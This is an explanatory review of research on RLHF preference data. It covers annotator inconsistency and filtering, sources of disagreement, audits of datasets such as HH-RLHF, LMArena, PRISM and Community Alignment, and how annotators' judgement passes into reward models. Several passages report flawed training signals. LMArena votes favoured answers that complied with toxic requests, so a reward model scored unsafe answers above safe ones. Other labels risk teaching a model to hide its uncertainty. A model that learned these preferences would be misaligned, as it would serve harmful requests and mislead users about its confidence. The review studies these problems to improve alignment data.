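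For the second dataset, described in *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful), using their own values. No questions were repeated, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. For these three, annotators' two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

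In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly worse. Annotators rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 8% of cases.

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and annotators may not have agreed. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, which suggests that annotators as a group saw a difference. But a swing from 100 to 0 is hard to explain as a considered view.

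### What happens when designers remove inconsistent annotators

To study the effects of filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random selections of that person's ratings

A score near 0 means someone rates everything within a theme alike. A score of 1 means their ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts.

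The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65. Inconsistent annotators tended to rate harm lower rather than err equally in both directions, so removing them would make the data stricter.

The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves, although the paper's summary presents them as the shift that filtering causes. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by half that, about 6.6 points.

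The summary also reports that filtering reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, where "harmful" means that most annotators gave a rating above 50. This figure appears to combine two filters. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Together that is 28 of 150 prompts, or just under 19%. Removing only the inconsistent annotators would reverse 17 verdicts, or 11%. Removing a random half of annotators would probably also change some verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many.

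A bigger problem with the score is that it could lead the filter to keep annotators who react to a prompt's topic and remove those who read the request. An annotator who gives 90 to every prompt about weapons and 20 to every prompt about privacy gets a score of 0. One who gives 90 to severe prompts and 20 to mild ones, whatever the theme, gets a score of around 1, despite judging each prompt more carefully. This is a real risk because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. It might also explain part of the link with strictness, because someone who reacts to an alarming topic will rate even its mild prompts as harmful.

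Age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested explained almost none of the differences in annotators' inconsistency. Designers who checked the filter for demographic bias would therefore probably find none, even though it left a stricter group of annotators.

Anyone who sticks to one reading of "helpful" passes a consistency check, so the filter can also remove someone who should stay. Suppose three annotators compare the two answers to the tired user on two different days. The first always picks A because it is informative, and the second always picks B because it is cautious. The third sees the point of both readings and picks A one day and B the next. A consistency filter removes the third annotator and keeps the other two. The designers need to know that those two read the instruction differently.

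To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a statistical test called differential item functioning. Researchers match people from different groups who answer similarly overall, then look for questions on which the groups still differ. The test works best when researchers already know which groups to compare. If the different readings don't follow nationality, age or another recorded trait, interviews are a better choice.

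Basic consistency checks are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough to estimate consistency reliably, but that seems optimistic if the designers plan to dismiss people based on the result. Someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats.

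### The case for keeping disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the causes of annotator disagreement into four broad groups. Some prompts were underspecified, so annotators guessed differently about what the user wanted. Some annotators preferred a different style, such as a longer or more formal answer. Others disagreed about whether the model should have refused. Annotation errors, the fourth group, caused only a minority of the disagreements, so it is risky to treat disagreement as noise.

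Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't reliably distinguish pairs that divide annotators from pairs on which everyone agrees. Majority labels don't record the split, and even when designers keep every vote, a single score per answer can't show whether people are indifferent or divided. They also found that language models acting as judges tended to pick a clear winner even when people were divided.

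Li and colleagues built PluriHarms on the view that disagreement carries information. They found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to rate them as less harmful. These and other traits explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation was between prompts, which limited how much traits could explain. Still, much of the disagreement in their data could be noise.

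The researchers' better evidence is that models predicted ratings more accurately when tailored to individual annotators. Tailoring shouldn't help if the differences between annotators were only random. Part of the improvement may come from learning that some annotators give higher numbers than others, which is a stable difference, though not the same as a difference in values.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues want designers to preserve differences between people with genuine preferences, and Zhang and colleagues accept that some disagreements are errors. In practice, a designer has to work out whether a given disagreement is an error or a genuine difference in preference.

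Filtering is right when an annotator hasn't read the answer or has no preference about it. Designers learn nothing about anyone's values from a score of 47 for an answer that only repeats the prompt, or from three different scores for the same greeting. Filtering is also reasonable when annotators are only supposed to extend the designers' judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether consistency filters produce better reward models.

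Keeping disagreement in the data is right when annotators stand by their choices and the designers want to know what different people think. This is often the case when annotators judge whether a chatbot should refuse a request.

When a prompt is underspecified and annotators disagree because they guessed differently about what the user wanted, designers could add the missing context or include an answer that asks the user a question. Neither dropping nor keeping the annotators' labels would teach the model what this user needs.

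### Distortions that can pass every check

Agreement checks find annotators who differ from the rest, so they can't find a mistake that everyone shares. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could cause a shared mistake, because annotators who work under sustained stress, or who read a lot about abuse and self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper sets out this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but reports no measured effects. Most of the evidence it cites on psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers.

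Their arithmetic does show how a small shared bias could matter. Suppose people normally split evenly between a comforting answer and a practical one, but a fifth of the labels come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose comfort. The comforting answer's share rises from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. With β at 0.1, ideal training would turn this gap into odds of about 3.3 to 1 in favour of comfort. The expected agreement rate would rise only from 50% to 50.2%, so designers who monitored agreement would not notice the bias.

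Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the bias, and it might not add much information. In another of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group means they provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Nobody has measured the real correlation among people who do this work.

A developer could test this hypothesis by checking whether annotators' choices change over a session or after several distressing prompts in a row. If the choices stay stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the rules, the hypothesis loses support. Outsiders can study a finished chatbot's style, but an unusually comforting chatbot would be weak evidence because its developer may have intended that style.

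There is more direct evidence that some annotators don't supply their own judgement at all. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI to do their work. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but the article gives no rate. It also doesn't establish whether the dismissed contractors were comparing answers, writing them or doing other tasks. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it prohibits the use of language models and removes people who break the rule.

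Another contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Gold labels should catch someone who does this often. A few such people also have a limited effect on a large dataset. If they reversed 5% of the labels, a 70% preference would appear in the data as 68%.

AI use is harder to catch. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers of contractors' work should not use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern instead. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Most of these signs appear only in written text. If a contractor asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice, speed may be the only sign, and the contractor can hide that by waiting.

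Filters based on agreement or consistency could even favour these contractors. A chatbot may give much the same verdict each time, and two contractors who consult the same chatbot will usually agree with each other. Both could score better than a careful person who struggles to choose between the tired user's answers, and the designers would keep the two contractors' labels as reliable human judgement.

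## What audits find in preference datasets

Preference datasets contain prompts, answers and labels, but seldom the instructions annotators received or the reasons for their choices. Researchers who audit these datasets therefore have to infer what influenced the choices. They look for differences between answers that recur across thousands of pairs, then check which of those differences correlate with an answer being chosen.

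*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) names these two stages. A *measurable preference* is a difference between paired answers on which a dataset could reveal a preference. An *expressed preference* is a difference that predicts which answer annotators chose. For example, a label on two answers to the tired user could reveal something about the annotator's taste in formatting if one answer has bullet points and the other has paragraphs, but not if both have bullet points.

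### Turning pairs of answers into a list of differences

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. For each pair of answers, subtracting one list from the other gives a record of how the two differ, but a person can't read it.

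To make the records readable, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each record from a limited set of recurring components called features. They allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active for a typical pair. A feature's value can be positive or negative. If the feature stands for bullet points, a positive value means that the first answer has more of them, and a negative value means that the second does.

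The network's features have no labels, so for each one, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs with high values and asked what distinguished the answers. They did this five times with different pairs, then had a smaller model apply each description to 300 new pairs. They kept the description that best matched the feature's values, and dropped the feature if even the best match could have been due to chance.

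Finally, they used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen. They held the difference in word count constant because annotators often favour longer answers, and the estimated effect of a feature such as "gives examples" could otherwise include the effect of length.

The results are differences in win rate. A figure of −14 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins 14 percentage points less often than its rival, or about 43% of the time against 57%. This is easy to misread as a fall in the answer's chances from 50% to 36%.

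### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues measured how much they had missed by comparing predictions from the features with those of an ordinary reward model they trained on the same labels. They scored both on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the share of the reward model's improvement over guessing that the features recovered.

| Dataset | Reward model | Features | Share recovered |
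|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

On average across datasets, the list captures 67% of the signal a reward model would learn from the annotators, which is impressive for a list short enough to read in a minute. For HH-RLHF, however, it misses most of that signal. Much of the loss occurs before the autoencoder, since even the full embeddings recover only about half of the signal.

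The researchers also compared the features with written explanations that some of Community Alignment's annotators gave for their choices. The autoencoder was not given these explanations. An AI judge matched 60% of them to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with a chance rate of 33%, measured with four features picked at random from the inactive ones. This supports the claim that the features describe things annotators notice. However, the judge checked only for a shared topic, so an explanation praising a list would match a feature for avoiding lists.

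Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 of the most predictive features and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful. These ratings suggest that the descriptions are clearly worded, but they don't test whether the descriptions are true.

### Refusals in HH-RLHF and LMArena

In HH-RLHF's labels, answers that engage with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lose 14 points. On LMArena, by contrast, the strongest preference is against answers that refuse the user's request. They lose 31 points, so they win only about a third of the time.

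The two datasets came from very different people and tasks. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors type their own prompts, compare answers from two models and vote. The site uses the votes to produce a popular ranking of models, and developers also use them as training data. A visitor who has just asked for something is likely to resent a refusal. Part of HH-RLHF's 14 points comes from the reversed choices of Anthropic's red-teamers, who had been asked to identify harm, which is different from wanting a chatbot to refuse. Comparing the two datasets can't show how much of the gap comes from instructions, because the prompts, answers and people also differ.

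Movva and colleagues looked at the LMArena pairs with the highest values for refusal. In most, one model had declined a toxic request, often a sexual one, and the other had complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the compliant answer.

The researchers then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the result. They tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the best answer from several. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its scores on other abilities, such as maths and following instructions, barely changed.

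A thousand labels out of a very large dataset had evidently led the reward model to score unsafe answers above safe ones. The corrected version still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with it. Reversing a label is a reasonable choice for a developer, but it replaces the voter's wishes with the designers' idea of safety, so the resulting model no longer reflects what LMArena's users preferred.

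The same votes affect which models look best. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking with the 1,000 labels reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

In HH-RLHF, answers that express uncertainty or deflect, instead of answering directly, also lose 14 points, although Anthropic's longer instructions asked for humility about important or sensitive questions. Annotators may have ignored that guidance or never seen it. They may also have followed it, because this feature counts both honest doubt and dodging the question, and most prompts may not have called for humility. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from these labels to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether.

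### The same instruction with different answers

PRISM and Community Alignment are better tests of the effect of instructions, because both projects asked people to talk to a chatbot about something that was important to them or represented their values.

PRISM's participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, including census-representative samples from the UK and the US. For each participant's opening message, the researchers drew answers independently from a pool of 21 language models. In later turns, participants compared alternative answers from the model they had liked best.

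*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset that Meta built in 2025. In total, 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India made about 233,000 comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B generated all the answers. It was instructed to produce several at once that represented diverse values. For each opening message, annotators chose from three of these answers and one ordinary answer.

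Movva and colleagues found that the two datasets can reveal quite different preferences. In PRISM, answers differ in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. An informative answer beats a refusal or a brief acknowledgement by 44 points. On controversial topics, participants disliked both answers that declined to give any opinion (−14 points) and answers that asserted a definite one (−8).

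None of the features in Community Alignment concerns refusal. Its answers nearly always engage with the prompt but differ in what they recommend. Annotators favoured practical steps over advice about mindset (+17 points). They also favoured cautious choices that respect tradition and authority (+17) and disfavoured luxury (−10).

The tired user could be offered very different answers under the two methods. If the answers came from several models, one might decline to discuss symptoms while another listed causes and blood tests, so an annotator's choice would show whether they wanted a chatbot to discuss health. If one model wrote four deliberately varied answers, all might discuss the tiredness, but one could suggest tests, another meditation, another leaning on family and another a cheaper gym. The same annotator, following the same instruction, would then show which kind of remedy they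 liked, but not whether they thought chatbots should discuss health, because all four answers did so.

Movva and colleagues slightly overstate the similarity when they say that the two groups had exactly the same instruction. Meta borrowed PRISM's wording on what to talk about, but added its own guidance on how to judge, telling annotators to rely only on their personal opinion and ignore what the company might value. Meta also had them judge prompts prepared in advance, which avoided politics and physical health. Some of the difference between the datasets must come from these prompts.

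### Changing only the answers

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that removes these complications. They used about 5,500 opening prompts from PRISM to make three datasets that differed only in where the answers came from. GPT-4o then played an annotator with one fixed preference, such as for traditional values, and picked the answer that fitted it best. They trained models on these choices and used the same GPT-4o annotator to compare the trained models' answers with the original model's.

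They used two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity.

The table gives the results for the smaller of two Llama models, after fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then DPO. The percentages show how often the judge rated the trained model's answer as a better fit for the target value than the original model's. A result of 50% means training had no effect.

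| Value the judge favoured | One model, answers sampled separately | PRISM's answers from 21 models | One model asked for diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The prompts, annotator and instruction were the same across each row. An annotator who always favoured traditional values taught the model almost nothing about them when the answers were ordinary, but changed it a great deal when the answers were varied. Annotators can only apply an instruction to differences between the answers, so whoever decides how to generate the answers limits the instruction's effect before any annotator reads it.

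A language model annotated the data and graded the results. Using a model as the annotator suits the question, because a human might have tired or changed their mind between datasets. The model's grades matched the researchers' own labels 86% of the time on the first scale and 78% on the second. Some of the other training methods produced smaller gains. One brought the larger model's secular-rational answers to only 55%, even with varied training answers.

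Drawing answers from more models helped surprisingly little, because the models resemble one another. On everyday prompts, four ordinary answers from the same model included at least one that leaned traditional only 15% of the time. Asking for diverse values raised this to 60%, even though the request didn't mention tradition.

It is less clear whether users miss these answers. In a survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues offered three hand-picked answers that reflected different values and one ordinary answer from Llama. People's choices among the hand-picked answers varied widely, and the researchers calculate that leading models' English answers match only 41% of people's preferences. But this calculation leaves out every time someone chose the ordinary answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random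 choice. Many people, at least in the US, seem content with what models already write.

### What participants asked for

Before their conversations, PRISM's participants each wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of replies, while no other value reached 25%.

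The participants meant different things by it. Some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing.

Truthfulness is also missing from the features that Movva and colleagues found in PRISM. Participants may have had no easy way to tell which answer was true, or the difference between true and false answers may be too subtle for the embeddings to capture. Many participants also asked for an AI that admits when it isn't sure, yet responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering lost 10 points. These preferences are consistent if the confident answers were correct, but the labels don't record whether they were.

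### Counting the values in a dataset

Another approach is to start from a list of values and count how often each one occurs. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) searched philosophy and related journals for papers on human values and grouped the values into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 items from HH-RLHF.

| Value | Share of items |
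|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 31% |
| Duty and accountability | 10% |
| Civility and tolerance | 8% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6% |
| Well-being and peace | 6% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3% |

Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Justice and rights was the least common category in all three, at 1.8% of HH-RLHF and as little as 0.04% of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. The classifier was right in 84% of the 500 results checked, so a figure as small as 0.04% shows little more than that the category is rare.

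These numbers mostly reflect what users asked about, not annotators' priorities. Wisdom and knowledge accounts for 33.8% of the answers that HH-RLHF's annotators chose and 33.7% of those they rejected. Justice and rights accounts for 1.8% of each. The shares nearly match because each item includes the user's message, which largely determines its category. A question about where to get a flu vaccine counts as information seeking, and one about buying a slave counts as justice and rights. Both answers to a prompt usually fall in the same category, so the annotator usually can't choose one value over another.

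The count does show what the conversations were about. Obi and colleagues argue that a model can't learn the many aspects of justice from so few examples. They recommend checking that a dataset covers the values its intended use requires, such as medical ethics for a medical chatbot.

Their categories also depend on judgement. The five researchers agreed closely (0.85 on a measure similar to kappa), but only after long discussions and practice. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had two people independently sort PRISM's written replies using a much longer list of values, kappa was 0.49.

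### Searching for the rules behind the choices

Some developers train models on choices that an AI makes under a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) builds on Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that instead infers principles from existing choices. A language model reads individual pairs of responses and suggests principles that could explain each choice. The method groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group, and tests how well that principle reproduces the recorded choices.

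Movva and colleagues compared Inverse Constitutional AI with their own method on five datasets, taking each method's top ten principles or features per dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of annotators' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. On LMArena, Inverse Constitutional AI produced general principles such as addressing the request with "creativity and clarity", and missed the preference for unsafe answers. But when they put both lists into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant. Each list contained something the other lacked, so neither can be the full set of rules that annotators followed.

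Feedback Forensics, the successor, usually tests a fixed list of 40 traits. For each pair, an AI judge decides which answer is more polite, more confident and so on, or that the trait doesn't apply. The method then calculates

strength = kappa between the trait and the human choices × share of pairs where the trait applies

In 10,000 conversations from LMArena, voters most favoured structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16). Refusing to answer scored only −0.05, although it was the strongest preference in the other audit. The results are compatible because refusal strongly affects votes when it occurs, but formatting differs in far more pairs. A refusal that wins about a third of its pairs has a kappa of roughly −0.31, and Movva and colleagues found the refusal feature in 16% of pairs. Multiplying the two gives −0.05. A designer worried about safety would therefore want a different ranking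 from one trying to predict most votes.

Findeis and colleagues also examined a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. All three favoured longer answers, but experts did so less (about 0.31) than non-experts (0.37) or GPT-4 Turbo (0.38).

### Other explanations for the same choices

According to Feedback Forensics, LMArena's voters also favoured factually correct answers (0.11), but this result relies on an AI judge that may not reliably identify them. In a check against two of the researchers, the judge agreed with them only 64% of the time about which answer was more accurate, compared with an average of 88% across ten traits. It also tended to rate the same answers as correct, long, well formatted and confident. Voters may have favoured accuracy, or both they and the judge may have been influenced by length, formatting and confidence.

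The choice of judge can greatly change a result. In a separate test of chatbots' styles, Findeis and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was rated more casual than GPT-4o with a strength of only 0.03 when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, but 0.63 when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same answers.

Even a correctly named feature may not be the reason for a choice. Community Alignment's annotators marked down by 34 points answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Indifference to the environment seems an unlikely reason, since about three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that asking Llama for diverse values had put sustainability into conversations where it didn't belong, and annotators chose the answer that helped. A beginner who wanted help building a website, for instance, got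 one answer about choosing a host that runs on renewable energy.

Values may still have played some part, since the size of this preference varied with annotators' politics and country. But a reward model receives only the labels, so it could learn to penalize sustainability in every context, even when a user asks how to cut their emissions.

Movva and colleagues held length constant, which removes one rival explanation but leaves many others, and they acknowledge that their results are correlations. In Community Alignment, lists beat paragraphs by 48 points, perhaps because annotators like lists or because the answers with lists had more practical content. Designers could test this by writing answer A for the tired user twice, once as a list and once in paragraphs, with the same causes and blood tests in each. If annotators no longer preferred the list, a reward model that had learned to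 favour bullet points would have learned a preference the annotators didn't have, even though their labels were accurate.

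## How much of the annotators' judgement reaches the trained model

If a reward model learns a preference that its annotators didn't have, a policy trained on its scores could end up even further from what they wanted. One way to measure how much of the annotators' judgement reaches the two models is to check which answers each prefers in pairs that annotators have already judged. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) did this with two safety datasets.

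"AI Alignment at Your Discretion" studies the room that principles leave an annotator to decide which answer is better. In one example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate, and the best answer depends on whether the annotator puts accuracy, referral to experts or calming the user first. The paper compares annotators to judges, who also have to weigh broad principles against each other in cases nobody foresaw. But judges usually have to give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them, while an annotator records only a label.

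### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Buyl and colleagues used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project to draw up a chatbot's principles with the public's help. The principles include "be helpful", "avoid harm", "avoid professional advice" and "protect free speech". For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one fitted each principle better, or found no clear difference. Each pair falls into one of three categories based on these judgements.

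| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other | "See a doctor" against "stop complaining": "be helpful" favours the first, and nothing favours the second |
| Conflict | At least two principles favour different answers | The list of causes and blood tests against "see a doctor": "be helpful" favours the list, and "avoid professional advice" favours the doctor |
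| Indifference | No principle favours either answer | "See a doctor" against "you should see a doctor" |

The researchers call an annotator's choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus among the principles. If the principles agree on 100 pairs and an annotator picks the other answer in 20 of them, the annotator's arbitrariness is 20%.

Conflicts between principles show which ones an annotator puts first. Suppose "be helpful" and "avoid professional advice" conflict on ten pairs of answers, and the annotator sides with "avoid professional advice" on seven, or 70% of the time. Buyl and colleagues give each principle a weight so that the gap between two weights predicts how often the annotator sides with one principle over the other, just as the gap between two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry model predicts how often one answer is preferred.

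The researchers rank the principles by weight. To compare two rankings, they calculate the discrepancy, which is roughly the share of all pairs of principles that the two rankings put in opposite order. It is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% for unrelated ones.

### Reward models stay close, but policies hardly move

The researchers applied these measures to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University. Principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs of responses. In the rest, either the principles agreed or none favoured one response over the other.

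Annotators went against the consensus in 28.9% of the consensus pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. (These are not shares of all pairs, or of the pairs in conflict.)

Buyl and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from two open language models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. They used these reward models to train policies with RLHF. The table shows figures for the policies before and after RLHF.

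| | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy with annotators, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy with annotators, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama policy | 66.1% → 67.3% | 48.2% → 50.3% | 69.0% → 71.2% | 51.3% → 51.9% |
| Mistral policy | 8.0% → 9.1% | 58.7% → 60.1% | 39.1% → 43.9% | 42.3% → 48.2% |
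| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models ranked the principles much as the annotators did, but went against the consensus somewhat less often. This may be because some of the annotators' arbitrary choices were mistakes that cancelled out in training.

The policies barely changed. All four discrepancies rose slightly, which would mean the policies moved away from the annotators, but the changes are smaller than the margins of error. Mistral did not go against the consensus more than half the time on HH-RLHF, although Buyl and colleagues write that both Llama and Mistral did.

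They conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human discretion on to a language model. Their test doesn't support that conclusion well, because they asked each policy which of two answers was better, while RLHF trains a policy to write high-scoring answers. A policy could learn to send every tired user to a doctor and still pick the list of blood tests when shown both. A better test would apply the principles to the answers each policy writes before and after training.

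PKU-SafeRLHF has separate human labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety. Compared with the order of principles in the overall labels, the order differed by 25.6% in the helpfulness labels, 32.1% in the safety labels and 25.1% for GPT-4o. Asking people a different question therefore changed the apparent order of principles about as much as replacing them with GPT-4o did. Part of the difference is by design, since the safety labels always rank an answer with none of 19 listed harms above an answer with any of them. But the result also fits the experiments in which new instructions changed annotators' choices.

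### A consensus the annotators never saw

"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for the annotators' choices, because nobody had given them these 21 principles. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, they were told to pick the more harmful answer. If both answers are harmless and one is more useful, "Be helpful" creates a consensus for the useful one, but the instruction gives the annotator no reason to choose either. If annotators had tossed a coin on 58% of the consensus pairs and followed the principles on the rest, their arbitrariness would be 29%.

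The instruction could also explain why the annotators ranked the principles as they did. "Reject conspiracy theories", "avoid racism and sexism" and "reject cruelty" came near the top, and "be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" near the bottom. Buyl and colleagues note that this matches the data's focus on harm, but they later treat the low rank of free expression as a flagrant failure to respect a fundamental right, which seems unfair to annotators who were asked to find the more harmful answer.

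GPT-4o's judgements are another weak point. In one published example, a user says that some people will always be rich and others poor. Five principles, including "value human equality", favoured an answer about inequality of opportunity. The other answer asked whether the user thought social classes were inevitable, and GPT-4o judged it better at avoiding professional advice. Neither answer gives professional advice, but this judgement alone changed the example from a consensus to a conflict.

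GPT-4o was also one of the audited models. The researchers acknowledge that it almost never went against the consensus because the consensus was its own. Claude and DeepSeek may have scored well partly because they interpret the principles as GPT-4o does. These models' low figures are therefore poor evidence that they apply principles more faithfully than people do.

The comparison between annotators and reward models is more reliable. GPT-4o's mistakes affect the results for both, so the similarity between the two sets of rankings is hard to explain unless the reward models learned something real from the labels.

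### Why reward models go against some human choices

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined which labels a reward model fails to learn. It compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on the same three plus HH-RLHF. Buyl and colleagues also audited the second model because it was the most downloaded reward model for HH-RLHF. The two studies are therefore not fully independent.

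Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer in HH-RLHF for 19 features. They called two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, *target features*, because the dataset's designers meant models to learn them. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were *spoiler features*, which a model might learn by accident. The researchers then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same.

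Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. After training, it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the annotators' choices therefore made the scores depend more on what the designers wanted, but they still depended a good deal on style.

The distinction between targets and spoilers depends partly on the researchers' judgement. For example, they counted breaches of privacy as a spoiler, but a designer could easily consider penalising them part of harmlessness.

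In 26% of pairs, the second model still gave a higher score to the answer that the annotator had rejected. The paper's abstract links this figure to pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the annotators, but the results give it for all 160,800 pairs in the dataset. The table's last column must leave out pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo had no preference, because there were so many that the rates of agreement could not be this high if they were included.

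| Effect of training on HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model began to agree with the annotator | 26% | 74% |
| Kept agreeing | 48% | 86% |
| Kept disagreeing | 18% | 34% |
| Stopped agreeing | 8% | 47% |

The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo tended to disagree with the same human choices. Assuming GPT-4 Turbo was indifferent equally often in all four groups, the reward model disagreed with the annotator in about 54% of the pairs where GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed, and in 14% of those where GPT-4 Turbo agreed. Some of these labels may have been mistakes that both models avoided. The two models may also share an idea of helpfulness and harmlessness, learned from similar text, that differs from the annotators'. Revel and colleagues couldn't test this without the models' pretraining data.

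A reward model that disagrees with 26% of labels may still have learned what annotators prefer. Suppose annotators would split 74 to 26 on every pair. Even a perfect reward model, which would always pick the majority's choice, would disagree with 26% of individual labels. Two annotators would agree about 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²), close to the 63% that Bai and colleagues measured. Real splits vary from pair to pair, but the match suggests that this reward model was near the limit of what a model can learn from such labels. Buyl and colleagues' reward models were more than fifteen times larger, yet they agreed with the harmlessness labels only about 75% of the time.

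Ambiguous pairs probably account for much of this. GPT-4 Turbo had no preference on 73% of pairs, and when the researchers read some themselves, they often couldn't tell the two answers apart. An earlier version of the paper, *SEAL* (2024), includes a pair in which a user asks about shooting a Chinese flag. One answer says "Sure", then tells the user to find another way to express themselves. The other tells the user to stop asking questions about the United States government. Neither answer is clearly more helpful or more harmless, so a reward model could learn little from either choice.

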